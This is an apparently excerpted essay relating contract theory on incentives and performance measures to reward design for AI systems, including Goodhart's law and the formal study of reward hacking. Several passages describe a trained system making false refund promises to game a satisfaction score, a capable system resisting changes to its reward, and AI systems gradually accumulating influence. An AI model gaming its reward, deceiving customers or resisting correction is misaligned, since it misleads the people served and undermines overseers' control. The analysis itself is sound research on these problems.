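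Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding a system for a wider range of outcomes. A system that tags photographs for a social network could also be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad publicity. They think Google's photo tagger, which labelled Black people as gorillas, probably hurt all of these. But these measures arrive late and depend on many other decisions, so one tagger's effect on them would be hard to detect. That much noise would raise the risk premium for a risk-averse employee, while in training it means the designer needs far more data.

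A human agent has his own goals, so the principal has to pay him to pursue hers. The designer of an artificial agent chooses its goal, so in principle the two start with the same goal and the reward need not work like a bribe. Their goals conflict only if the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, because the system can then earn more reward by acting against her interests. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Hadfield and Koh, compares the difficulty of specifying rewards to the incompleteness of contracts.

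As long as the designer can rewrite the reward, she can correct it without compensating the system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a more capable system might resist the change, and that the designer would then have to offer it something to give up its old reward. She would then face a participation constraint after all. They call this idea more speculative than the rest, since nobody knows how such systems will develop.

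A reward also serves a different purpose from a wage. An employer usually knows what hard work is but can't see whether the worker is doing it. If she could, she could write the action into the contract. A designer can record every action a policy takes, but she often doesn't know which action is right. In chess, for example, very few people could improve on a program's moves, but it is easy to tell who won. Rewarding the win lets the training process search for good moves.

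If the designer could specify the right action in every situation, she wouldn't need a reward. She could program the rule directly or use supervised learning, which trains a network to copy correct answers. A reward of 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other would teach the network the same answers more slowly.

### Where rewards cost money

Incentives become expensive again when the agent has goals that the designer didn't give it, or belongs to somebody else. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, use the example of a navigation app like Waze, which may want its users to explore quiet roads or drive past advertisers. The drivers want to get home, so the app has to offer them something, such as coupons. In the model, the agent has his own reward Rᴬ, the principal has a different one, Rᴾ, and she can add a bonus Rᴮ. Her problem is to

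maximise J(π, Rᴾ), where π is the agent's best policy for Rᴬ + Rᴮ, Rᴮ is never negative, and the bonuses add up to at most a budget B.

In their first example, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to him and 2 to the principal. Another path is worth 7 to him and 3.5 to her. With a budget of 1, she can put a bonus of 1 on the second path, which makes him indifferent between the two, and the model assumes that he breaks ties in her favour. Her favourite path is worth 6 to him and 5 to her, so she would need a budget of 2 to get him to take it.

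Deciding where to spend a limited budget can be hard. Suppose an agent may come to any of three junctions, with equal probability. At each one the principal would like him to make a detour, and the detours cost him 2, 3 and 4 and are worth 3, 4 and 6 to her. If bonuses were free, she would cover all three. With a budget of 5, she can pay for the first two, worth 7 in total, or for the third alone, worth 6. With a limited budget and hundreds of junctions, her choice becomes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable load under a weight limit. Ben-Porat and colleagues use it to prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and they develop fast approximations for two special kinds of environment.

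Rewards for intermediate steps also serve a different purpose when they cost money. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) describes a teacher who gains 5 if a student's program works. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives her a 0.9 chance of passing a mid-term presentation, which she fails without it. If she passes, the program is certain to work. If she fails, it has a 0.1 chance of working unless she puts in more work. The teacher can't charge her anything. If the teacher pays only for a working program, the payment has to be about 2.22 to get the early effort, which leaves the teacher about 2.53 on average. Paying 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for a working program leaves the teacher 2.66. This is cheaper because passing is better evidence of early effort than a working program is. In reinforcement learning, where rewards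 are free, a designer adds a reward halfway through a task only to speed up learning.

In several recent models, one or both parties to a paid contract are learning systems. The agents in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) learn by reinforcement, reject contracts with a negative expected return, and never have to pay the principal. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the principal and the agents all learn, and they interact repeatedly.

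Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, calculate what such a contract loses. A client hands a task to a contractor, an AI agent that picks a language model and decides how many tokens, or pieces of text, the model may generate. The client sees only the quality of the result. The contractor gets a share α of its value and pays for the tokens. With x tokens, quality is M(1 − e^(−kx)), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off at M. If a token costs c, the contractor buys none unless its share exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that, the quality it delivers is M(1 − τ/α), and the client keeps

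(1 − α) · M(1 − τ/α),

which is highest when α = √τ.

Take M = 100 and τ = 0.04. The client's best share for the contractor is then 0.2. The contractor delivers a quality of 80, the client keeps 64, and the contractor makes about 9.6 after paying for its tokens. If the contractor received the whole value, it would deliver a quality of 96, and the total surplus would be about 83 instead of 74. The client could reach that surplus by selling the task to the contractor for a fee, but she can't charge one in this model.

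The share also affects which model the contractor uses. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formula to real models answering mathematics questions. These included a small model whose accuracy levels off at 50 percent and a larger one that levels off at 82 percent and costs four times as much per token. The formula predicts that the contractor switches to the larger model at a share of 0.37. A learning algorithm that had to find the best choice by trial and error switched at 0.41.

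This contractor has two kinds of reward. Its developer can scale the numbers that train its algorithm at will and at no cost, but every increase in the share that the client pays comes out of her profit.

### Would AI agents earn rents?

The distinction helps with a dispute that began with a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which humans gradually lose control as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure and some come to seek influence for its own sake. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treated this as a claim about agency. He wrote that an agent who uses real resources has to be paid, and may earn rents when the principal can't see what it knows and does. But he added that economists have studied such rents at length and usually find them modest, even though their models typically assume perfectly rational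 agents. He knew of no finding that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things equal. He doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with less capable advisers.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. When they asked Christiano, he said that his scenario didn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would be enough for AI systems to build up influence, and the harm would come later, when they used it. Agency models cover the size of the rents but not what agents do with them.

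Carlier and Davidson also doubted that existing models could settle how large the rents would be. Nearly all these models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out unpleasant surprises. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They expected rents to grow if tasks became more complex or harder to monitor, and to shrink if competition increased, as it might because AIs are easy to copy. AI systems probably won't receive wages, but Carlier and Davidson thought computing power could replace money in the models.

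Hanson objected that they had overstated his position. He said he hadn't called the literature strong evidence against large rents, but had put the burden of argument on those who think AI will be radically different. He also wrote on Overcoming Bias that models with a principal of limited rationality and a perfectly rational agent do exist and don't show huge extra rents.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents, and cited a standard model in which it doesn't. Carlier and Davidson then weakened their claim that AI agents "will" earn some rents to "could", and suggested that only something close to perfect competition would remove them entirely. The lucky executive example suggests otherwise. His company couldn't see his effort, but he earned no rent as long as it could charge him. After that, competition couldn't remove his rent, because a rival who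 offered to take less than 25 for success would have had no reason to work hard. If AI agents are like him, making thousands of copies won't eliminate their rents, but having an owner who can post a bond for them will.

A system in training earns no rent, because it can't save or spend its reward. A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post wrote that people will mostly delegate to AI by setting its motivations, and that such a "contract" needs no court to enforce it. Hanson's premise that an agent has to be paid fits AI agents that sell their services, like Sreenivas and Larson's contractor. Carlier and Davidson expect people to own such agents at first, in which case the rent goes to the owner.

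## What remains in contract theory: measures that differ from value

Selling the firm to a risk-neutral agent makes incentives costless, but a sale isn't always possible. As Budde (2007) points out in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, a manager's contribution to a company's value often can't be separated from the company's other assets, so it can't be sold to him. The only source of loss is then the difference between what the principal wants and the measure she pays him on.

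Older models left this problem out. Gibbons (2001) argues in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that they did so by using "output", which sounds easy to measure, to mean everything the principal cared about except wages. In one of his examples, division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm. In another, the retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. Neither scheme would have worked better if the employees had been rich and indifferent to risk.

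### Baker's model

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that a contract based on a measure other than the principal's objective generally does not achieve the first best, even if the agent is risk-neutral.

The principal wants V and pays the agent a base amount s plus a piece rate b for each unit of a measure P. After signing, the agent learns which of several states of the world he is in and then chooses his effort e. The principal never learns the state. In state i, each unit of effort adds vᵢ to V and pᵢ to P, and effort costs the agent ½e².

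Since he earns b·pᵢ for each unit of effort, he works until the marginal cost of effort, which is e, equals b·pᵢ. The first-best effort is vᵢ. The contract therefore reaches the first best if and only if

b·pᵢ = vᵢ in every state i.

The ratio of effort's effect on the measure to its effect on value has to be the same in every state. If P is scaled so that b = 1, the two effects have to be equal. This condition doesn't depend on the shape of the effort cost, as long as marginal cost rises with effort.

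When the condition fails, the principal has to compromise. She can make the base negative, which amounts to charging for the job, so she keeps the whole surplus and chooses b to make its average as large as possible:

E[vᵢ·bpᵢ − ½(bpᵢ)²] = b·E[vᵢpᵢ] − ½b²·E[pᵢ²], which is highest at b* = E[vᵢpᵢ] / E[pᵢ²].

A statistician would recognise b* as the slope of the least-squares line, drawn through the origin, that predicts v from p.

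Baker's example has two equally likely states. A unit of effort adds 5 to the value and 10 to the measure in one state, and 10 to the value and 5 to the measure in the other. So E[vp] is 50, E[p²] is (100 + 25)/2 = 62.5, and the best rate is 50/62.5 = 0.8.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per unit of effort | 5 | 10 | |
| Measure added per unit of effort | 10 | 5 | |
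| First-best effort | 5 | 10 | 31.25 |
| Effort at a rate of 1 | 10 | 5 | 18.75 |
| Effort at a rate of 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

The agent works twice as hard in the state where his work is worth half as much. Lowering the rate from 1 to 0.8 reduces the loss, but the contract still yields only 64 percent of the first-best surplus.

The loss depends on what the agent knows. If he had to choose his effort before learning the state, a unit of effort would add 7.5 on average to both the value and the measure. A rate of 1 would then lead him to choose an effort of 7.5, for a surplus of about 28.1, the most anyone could achieve without knowing the state. An agent who knows the state could produce a surplus of 31.25, but under the best single rate he produces 20, because he uses his knowledge to raise the measure. Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents are worse for their principals, but here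 the better-informed agent is worse, even with the best rate for each. If the principal also knew the state, she could pay a rate of 0.5 in the first state and 2 in the second, and lose nothing.

Baker uses the model to explain how people game performance measures, and gives patents as an example. A firm wants valuable inventions but pays its researchers for patents. The researchers, unlike the firm, know which ideas are easy to patent and which are valuable, so they work on the easy ones. The first state in the table would be an idea that yields many patents of little value.

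Baker also applies the model to sales commissions. The company pays a salesperson a share of revenue but wants profit, so the ratio v/p for each product is its profit margin. If all products have the same margin, a commission on revenue works as well as one on profit. If margins differ and the salesperson knows which customers will buy what, a commission on revenue steers effort toward products that are easy to sell in large amounts, regardless of their margins.

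### The angle between measure and value

Choosing a different effort in each state is formally the same as dividing effort among several tasks, as Holmström and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A principal who can't tell which state the agent acted in has the same problem as one who can't tell which task the agent worked on. Baker's problem can therefore be drawn as a picture.

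Suppose the agent puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into another, at a cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂². Value is V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Now θ is the angle between the vectors f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂).

The surplus, f·a − ½|a|², can also be written as

½|f|² − ½|a − f|²,

where |f| is the length of f. So the first-best efforts are a = f, and the principal loses half the squared distance between the actual efforts and these. An agent paid a rate b on the measure chooses a = b·g. He can therefore only move along the line through g, and the rate decides how far he goes. The best the principal can do is to bring him to the point on that line closest to f. Gibbons gives the rate that does this:

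b* = (|f| / |g|) · cos θ.

The surplus is then ½|f|²·cos²θ, which is a share cos²θ of the first best. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) uses this share as an index of congruence. It builds on papers from 2000 and 2002 in which Baker proposed the cosine itself.

If f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), both tasks are equally valuable but the measure covers only the first. The best rate is 1, and the agent responds with an effort of 1 on the first task. No rate gets any effort on the second, so the surplus is ½, compared with 1 at the first best.

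Holmström's example of manipulation reverses this case. The principal values only the first activity but the measure counts both, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The angle is again 45 degrees and the share again a half, but the best rate is now only ½, because half of the resulting effort is wasted.

| Value f | Measure g | Angle | Best rate | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 50% |
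| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.5 | 50% |
| (5, 10) | (10, 5) | 37° | 0.8 | 64% |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | 0 | 0% |
| (1, 1) | (10, 10) | 0° | 0.1 | 100% |

The third row is Baker's example, with the two states in place of tasks. In the last row, the measure counts the right things in units that are too small, and a lower rate corrects this at no loss. Gibbons calls this scaling and distinguishes it from alignment, which depends on the angle.

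The cosine formula assumes that effort on one task doesn't make the other easier or harder, and Budde shows what changes when it does. Suppose the principal values only the first task, the measure counts both, and the cost of effort is a₁² − a₁a₂ + a₂², so that work on each task makes the other easier. The first-best efforts are then ⅔ and ⅓, with some effort on the second task only because it makes the first easier. The best contract on the measure leads to efforts of ½ and ½ and yields three quarters of the first-best surplus, compared with half when the tasks don't interact. If the middle term is positive, the tasks compete and the same measure yields only a third (assuming that efforts can't be negative). The quality of a measure therefore depends on the agent's cost of effort as well as on the measure and the value, because the principal's loss comes from the difference between the efforts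 she gets and the efforts she wants.

### Why noise doesn't matter

A measure can also be wrong because it is noisy. Suppose that P contains a random error with variance σ² that averages zero whatever the agent does. For an agent whose aversion to risk is r, Budde splits the share of the first best that a contract can reach into two factors:

cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²).

A risk-neutral agent has r = 0, so the second factor is 1 no matter how large σ² is.

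For example, suppose that f = (1, 1) and the principal can choose between two measures. One counts the first task without error. The other covers both tasks equally, but its error has a variance of 100. At the first-best efforts, this noisy measure would average 2 with a standard deviation of 10, so a single reading would provide almost no information about the agent's effort. With a risk-neutral agent, it still achieves the first best, while the precise measure achieves only half of it. The noise matters once the agent is risk-averse. The two measures are equally good at r = 0.02, and at r = 1 the noisy one achieves only about 2 percent of the first best.

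A measure's correlation with value therefore does not show whether it gives good incentives, and Gibbons credits Baker with dispelling the idea that it does. A division's accounting earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long-term work that the share price reflects. Suppose, as an extreme case, that value is a₁ + ε and the measure is a₂ + ε, where ε is the same luck in both. The two are perfectly correlated as long as the agent's efforts stay the same, but pay based on the measure would produce effort only on the second task, which adds nothing to value. Conversely, the noisy measure with a variance of 100 could be almost uncorrelated with value and still give perfect incentives.

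For a risk-neutral agent, then, the remaining measurement problem is congruence, the degree to which the measure and the value respond to his actions in the same way. Congruence is easy to confuse with precision, because an error can look random to the principal without being random to the agent. In Baker's example, the measure overstates the value of effort by 5 in one state and understates it by 5 in the other. These errors cancel across many states, so a principal who compared averages would find nothing wrong. But the agent knows the state before he acts, so he can choose to work when the error is in his favour.

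The same distinction applies to a reward for a learning system. Random scoring errors that average out for every action leave the ranking of policies unchanged, although the designer needs more training data. Errors that depend on the situation change the ranking when the policy can recognise the situation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the results of Baker and of Holmström and Milgrom to AI, on the grounds that the structure of the measure is unusually transparent there.

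### Combining several measures

A principal with more than one measure can put a different rate on each. The agent's efforts are then a weighted sum of the measure vectors, with the rates as weights. The principal can therefore reach the first best if some weighted sum equals f, which means f has to lie in the span of the measures.

Suppose that f = (1, 2), so the second task is worth twice as much as the first. One measure counts total effort, (1, 1), and another counts only the first task, (1, 0). No measure covers the second task separately, but

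2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, 0) = (1, 2).

The principal pays 2 for each unit of the total and deducts 1 for each unit of the first task, so the agent earns 1 per unit of the first task and 2 per unit of the second. Pay based on the total alone would achieve 90 percent of the first best, and pay based on the first task alone only 20 percent, but pay based on both achieves all of it. A measure that would be a poor basis for pay on its own can therefore be very useful for correcting another measure.

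If no combination of the measures equals f, the principal picks the one that comes closest. In Budde's scorecard paper, the weights are the coefficients from a least-squares regression of f on the measure vectors. If three tasks are equally valuable and only two of them are measured, each separately, the principal gets two thirds of the first best.

A second measure would also solve Baker's example. Suppose the firm could record the hours its researchers worked, and that an hour is a unit of effort in either state. The measure vectors would be (10, 5) and (1, 1), and the value vector is

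15·(1, 1) − 1·(10, 5) = (5, 10).

The firm should pay 15 an hour and deduct 1 for every unit of the original measure. The deduction makes sense because a researcher who gets many patents per hour must be working on the easy ideas. In practice, researchers could avoid the deduction by not filing the patents. Holmström and Milgrom note that negative rates have this problem in general, because the principal can do no better than a rate of zero when the agent can lower the measure at no cost.

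Budde asked whether these conditions hold for the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed in 1992 for judging companies by both financial and non-financial measures. He calls a set of measures balanced if the agent can't change one of them without also changing another or the value. For a set without redundant measures, he proves that balance is enough for a linear contract to reach the first best with a risk-neutral agent, and that the best contract then gives every measure some weight. Kaplan and Norton had worried that pay formulas would let managers collect large bonuses by doing well on a few objectives and badly on others. Budde finds no theoretical reason for this concern if the scorecard is balanced and the weights are right.

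But because such a contract needs every measure, losing one puts the first best out of reach. This is likely, since some measures come from surveys of customers or employees, which a court may be unable to verify. Companies sometimes fill the gap with discretionary bonuses. *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) adds such a bonus to the model as a payment B(V) based on the agent's total contribution, which both parties can see but a court can't. The principal pays it only to preserve the relationship. If the parties are patient enough, the bonus can equal the whole contribution and no formal measure is necessary; otherwise, she can credibly promise only a smaller bonus.

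An agent with n tasks might require n independent measures, unless the value lies in the span of fewer. In Baker's version each state counts as a task, so the number grows with what the agent knows and the principal doesn't. A policy that responds differently to millions of situations can diverge from what its designer wants in at least that many ways.

### What a better measure is worth

Better measures cost money, so the principal has to decide how much congruence to buy. Gibbons and Kaplan describe the simplest case, in which she can pay an amount k either to replace the measure with one that has a smaller angle or to use both measures. The angles determine how much she should be willing to pay.

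Suppose that f points in the direction (1, 1), the first-best surplus is $1 million, and the current measure is (1, 0). The contract yields $500,000. A better measure, (1, ½), would give the second task half as much weight as the first. It is about 18 degrees from f and yields 90 percent of the first-best surplus, so the principal should pay up to $400,000 for it. A perfect measure would add only another $100,000. The gains shrink because the share cos²θ is nearly flat when θ is close to zero. If removing the last few degrees is expensive, the principal should leave them.

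A small improvement also helps little when the measure is very bad or already very good. Reducing the angle from 90 degrees to 80 adds 3 percentage points to the share, from 45 to 35 adds 17, and from 10 to zero adds 3. The surplus is proportional to the square of the length of f, so if each unit of effort were worth twice as much, every improvement would be worth four times as much.

Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, lets the principal choose how intensively to measure. A higher intensity m reduces the angle at a rising cost C(m). The principal in this model can't charge the agent, so she gets only ¼|f|²·cos²θ, and the best intensity satisfies

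¼|f|² · sin(2θ) · (−dθ/dm) = C′(m).

The left side is what she gains from measuring slightly more and the right side is what it costs. Thiele limits the analysis to starting angles of at most 45 degrees, where the gains are certain to diminish as she measures more.

An agent who can't pay a fee gets a rent of ⅛|f|²·cos²θ, which distorts the principal's choice of measure. The rent rises as the measure improves, because the principal then offers a larger bonus. In the example with $1 million at stake, the better measure would raise the principal's profit by $200,000 and the agent's rent by $100,000. If the measure cost $250,000, she wouldn't buy it, even though she and the agent would together gain $300,000. If the agent could pay a fee, she would keep the full gain of $400,000 and buy it. A reward designer doesn't pay rents either, so she has as much reason to improve her measure as a principal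 whose agent can pay a fee.

The principal may also hire a supervisor to do the measuring, for example an inspector who checks the quality of goods that a machine only counts. This creates a second moral hazard problem, because the principal can't see how carefully the inspector checks. Thiele finds that a supervisor whose own work is easy enough to judge is most useful when the existing measure is poor. If the existing measure is fairly good, a supervisor has to be much more efficient than the principal to be worth the extra incentive cost.

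### Paying less for what is easy to measure

If better measures are unavailable, the principal can weaken the incentives she gives. Holmström and Milgrom begin with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills that standardised tests cover. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

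In their model, teaching takes effort of two kinds, and the school can measure only the results for basic skills. Teachers also teach some higher-order thinking without any bonus. For a risk-neutral teacher, the best rate on test scores is

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, from the teacher's cost function, is the amount of higher-order teaching that each extra unit of basic teaching displaces. If the two kinds of teaching are equally valuable, with B₁ = B₂ = 1, and each unit of basic teaching displaces half a unit of the other, the best rate is ½. If higher-order thinking is instead worth three times as much, the formula gives −½. A negative rate would reward teachers for lowering test scores, which they could easily do, so the school should pay no bonus. If teaching one skill makes it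 easier to teach the other, the ratio is negative and the rate should be above 1.

In the early 1990s, the University of Rochester's business school changed how it evaluated and rewarded its faculty. Teaching improved significantly, but research output fell (Brickley and Zimmerman, cited in Thiele).

Holmström and Milgrom also prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage even when the agent is risk-neutral and the principal can measure part of his work. In their example, a home remodeling contractor divides his time between careful work, which nobody can measure, and finishing on schedule, which is easy to check. He finds an hour of either equally burdensome, and is happy to work up to some number of hours, say eight, without a bonus. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner without careful work.

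With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how he divides the eight hours and is willing to do as the homeowner asks. If the value of the job in thousands of dollars is the square root of (careful hours × hours spent on speed), four hours of each make it worth $4,000. If she offers even the smallest bonus for speed, he earns more from every hour he moves to speed, so he moves all of them and the job is worth nothing. A penalty for speed would make him spend no time on it, and the job would again be worth nothing. Holmström and Milgrom think this explains why home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify its quality and check it.

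They use the same reasoning to explain who works as an employee. An independent contractor owns the equipment or the customer relationships and gains or loses as their value changes, so nobody has to measure how well he looks after them. The principal can then offer strong incentives for immediate results without making the contractor neglect these assets. An employee has no such stake, so strong incentives for sales would make him neglect them. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time. Their franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants, who did much the same work, typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Researchers found that electronics firms were most likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, where each person's sales were hard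 to measure.

An employer can also change the job. Holmström and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking. If the tasks can't be split, the employer can restrict whatever competes for the worker's attention, for example by forbidding private business during working hours. The harder it is to measure the work she wants, the stricter these rules should be. A fixed wage gets good work from the home contractor only because he would work eight hours without a bonus and has no reason of his own to prefer one task to the other.

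## Why free incentives make a wrong measure more harmful

An employer who suspects that her performance measure is wrong can lower the bonus or pay a fixed wage. A designer can also scale down a reward, but as with the robot in the maze, this doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return.

Suppose a company trains a system to answer complaints and rewards it according to how satisfied customers say they are. The system can promise a refund the company doesn't owe, solve the customer's problem, or send a link to a help page.

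| | Promise a refund | Solve the problem | Send a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Designer value | −1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The measure is wrong only about false promises, yet training on it produces a system that makes only false promises. A false promise still gets the highest reward whether the designer multiplies the reward by 0.1 or by 100.

Now suppose a human does the same job for a bonus of b times the measure. The work of solving a problem costs him 0.1, and lying to a customer costs him 0.3 because he dislikes it. He therefore gets b − 0.3 from promising a refund, 0.9b − 0.1 from solving the problem and 0.5b from sending a link. He solves the problem as long as b is between 0.25 and 2, so the employer can get the best action with the same faulty measure by offering a bonus of 1. If she can't charge him a fee, she has no reason to go above 2, since a bonus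 of 2 already pays him 1.8 for work worth 0.9.

This protection depends on how much the worker dislikes the bad action. If lying didn't bother him, he would prefer it to solving problems however small the bonus, and the employer would have to pay a fixed wage. In Baker's model the protection is gradual. Each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, so a lower bonus rate reduces the misdirected effort in proportion. Designers can imitate this by adding a penalty, commonly for moving away from an earlier version of the policy, and the size of the reward then matters again.

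### How much harm one error can do

Let G(π) = J(π, R) − F(π) be the amount by which the measure overstates the value of a policy π, with both in the same units. Call the policy with the highest measured reward π̂ and the policy with the highest value π*. Since J(π̂, R) is at least J(π*, R),

F(π*) − F(π̂) ≤ G(π̂) − G(π*).

The left side is the value the designer loses by training on the measure. In the example, the measure overstates the value of false promises by 2 and is right about solving problems, so she can lose at most 2, and she loses 1.9.

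Many errors do no harm, such as overstating every policy by the same amount or being wrong about a policy that still doesn't get the highest score. If the system couldn't promise refunds, the measure could score the link at 0.8 instead of 0.5 and training would still make the system solve problems.

But a single large error is enough if training finds it. Suppose that one of a thousand kinds of reply gets far too high a score. A designer who checks 100 kinds at random has a 90 percent chance of missing it. If she does, her estimate of the measure's average accuracy will be very high, but a learner that tries all thousand kinds will settle on the one she missed.

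### Why the best policy sits at a corner

The same thing happens in tasks with many steps, because of the form of the expected return. Let η(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in situation s, counting later times at a discount:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The expected return is then the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all situations and actions. It is like a shopping bill in which the policy sets the quantities and the reward sets the prices.

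If there are finitely many situations and actions, the quantities that policies can achieve form a solid shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation. For the complaints system the shape is a triangle. Each corner is one of the three actions, and the centre is choosing among them with equal probability. Since the return changes at a constant rate along any straight line, it is highest at a corner, or across a whole edge or face if there is a tie.

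A worker's cost of effort is curved, so his best choice usually lies between the extremes and changes smoothly with his bonus, whereas a learner's best choice jumps. If the measured reward for false promises rises slowly from −1 to 1, the system keeps solving problems until that reward passes 0.9, when the designer's value drops from 0.9 to −1. In the contract models, a measure at an angle of 30 degrees to the value always yields 75 percent of the first best. A learner trained on such a measure might lose nothing or a great deal, depending on where the corners of its set of feasible choices are.

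### Measures that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a measure is safe no matter what path training takes. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂).

If R₁ is the measure and R₂ is the value, switching from policy π to π′ raises measured reward and lowers value. If no such pair of policies exists, R₁ and R₂ are unhackable.

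One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because a gain in measured reward never comes with a loss of value. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning only the other two rooms, even though cleaning the other two is worth more.

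The safe reward stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on the measure and is worth 0.5. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem:

*If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable on it, and neither of which gives every policy the same return, rank all the policies in it in the same order.*

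If an open set contains a policy, it also contains every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as the reward depends only on the current state and action.

The proof is easiest to see if a policy can choose randomly between two plans at the start and then follow the chosen plan throughout. Suppose that the measure and the value are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise has returns on both the measure and the value that rise steadily with λ. Any other policy π matches some mixture on the measure and some mixture on the value. If the two mixtures differed, one halfway between them would score higher than π on one and lower on the other, so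 the pair would be hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every π, which means that the measure and the value rank all policies alike.

Considering only policies whose measured return is within some small amount of the best doesn't help, because the set of all such policies contains an open set. The same is true of the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem doesn't apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. The cleaning robot that never acts at random is an example. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with another that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Some infinite sets without an open subset also allow such pairs, and others don't.

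Large language models probably belong with these unsettled cases. Such a model can be given far more different texts than it has parameters, so the set of policies it can reach has too few dimensions to contain an open set in the space of all possible policies. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the rewards for these models are hackable, though they may still be.

Hackable rewards also don't always lead to hacking, as Skalse and colleagues point out. The definition counts behaviours with high value and low measured reward, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is a system that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. In the complaints example, suppose that promising a refund were worth 10 instead of −1. The measure would still be hackable, because it scores solving the problem at 0.9 and an even mixture of refunds and links at 0.75, even though the mixture is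 worth more, at 5.25. But full training would lead to the best action.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, if training can reach any policy, a reward for a narrow task is always hackable with respect to people's broader values. They recommend restricting policies, limiting optimisation or using methods that don't maximise a reward.

### When to stop optimising

Limiting optimisation helps when the measure is a good guide at first but a bad one later. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and people often state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use the corners to explain it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

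The angle between two rewards, computed after removing the parts that no policy can affect, is zero exactly when they rank all policies alike. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, raising measured reward from a random starting policy also raises value at first. Training then reaches the boundary of what policies can achieve and has to turn to follow it, and the new direction may lower value.

The complaints system can show this if the values are different. Suppose that a false promise is worth 0.6, solving the problem 0.9 and sending a link 0. The measured rewards are still 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the angle is now exactly 30 degrees. Training that always moves in the direction of steepest improvement passes through these points:

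| | Refund | Solve | Link | Measured reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Edge of the triangle | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

As it moves to the edge, the system learns to stop sending links, which is an improvement on both counts. After that, it can make more false promises only by solving fewer problems.

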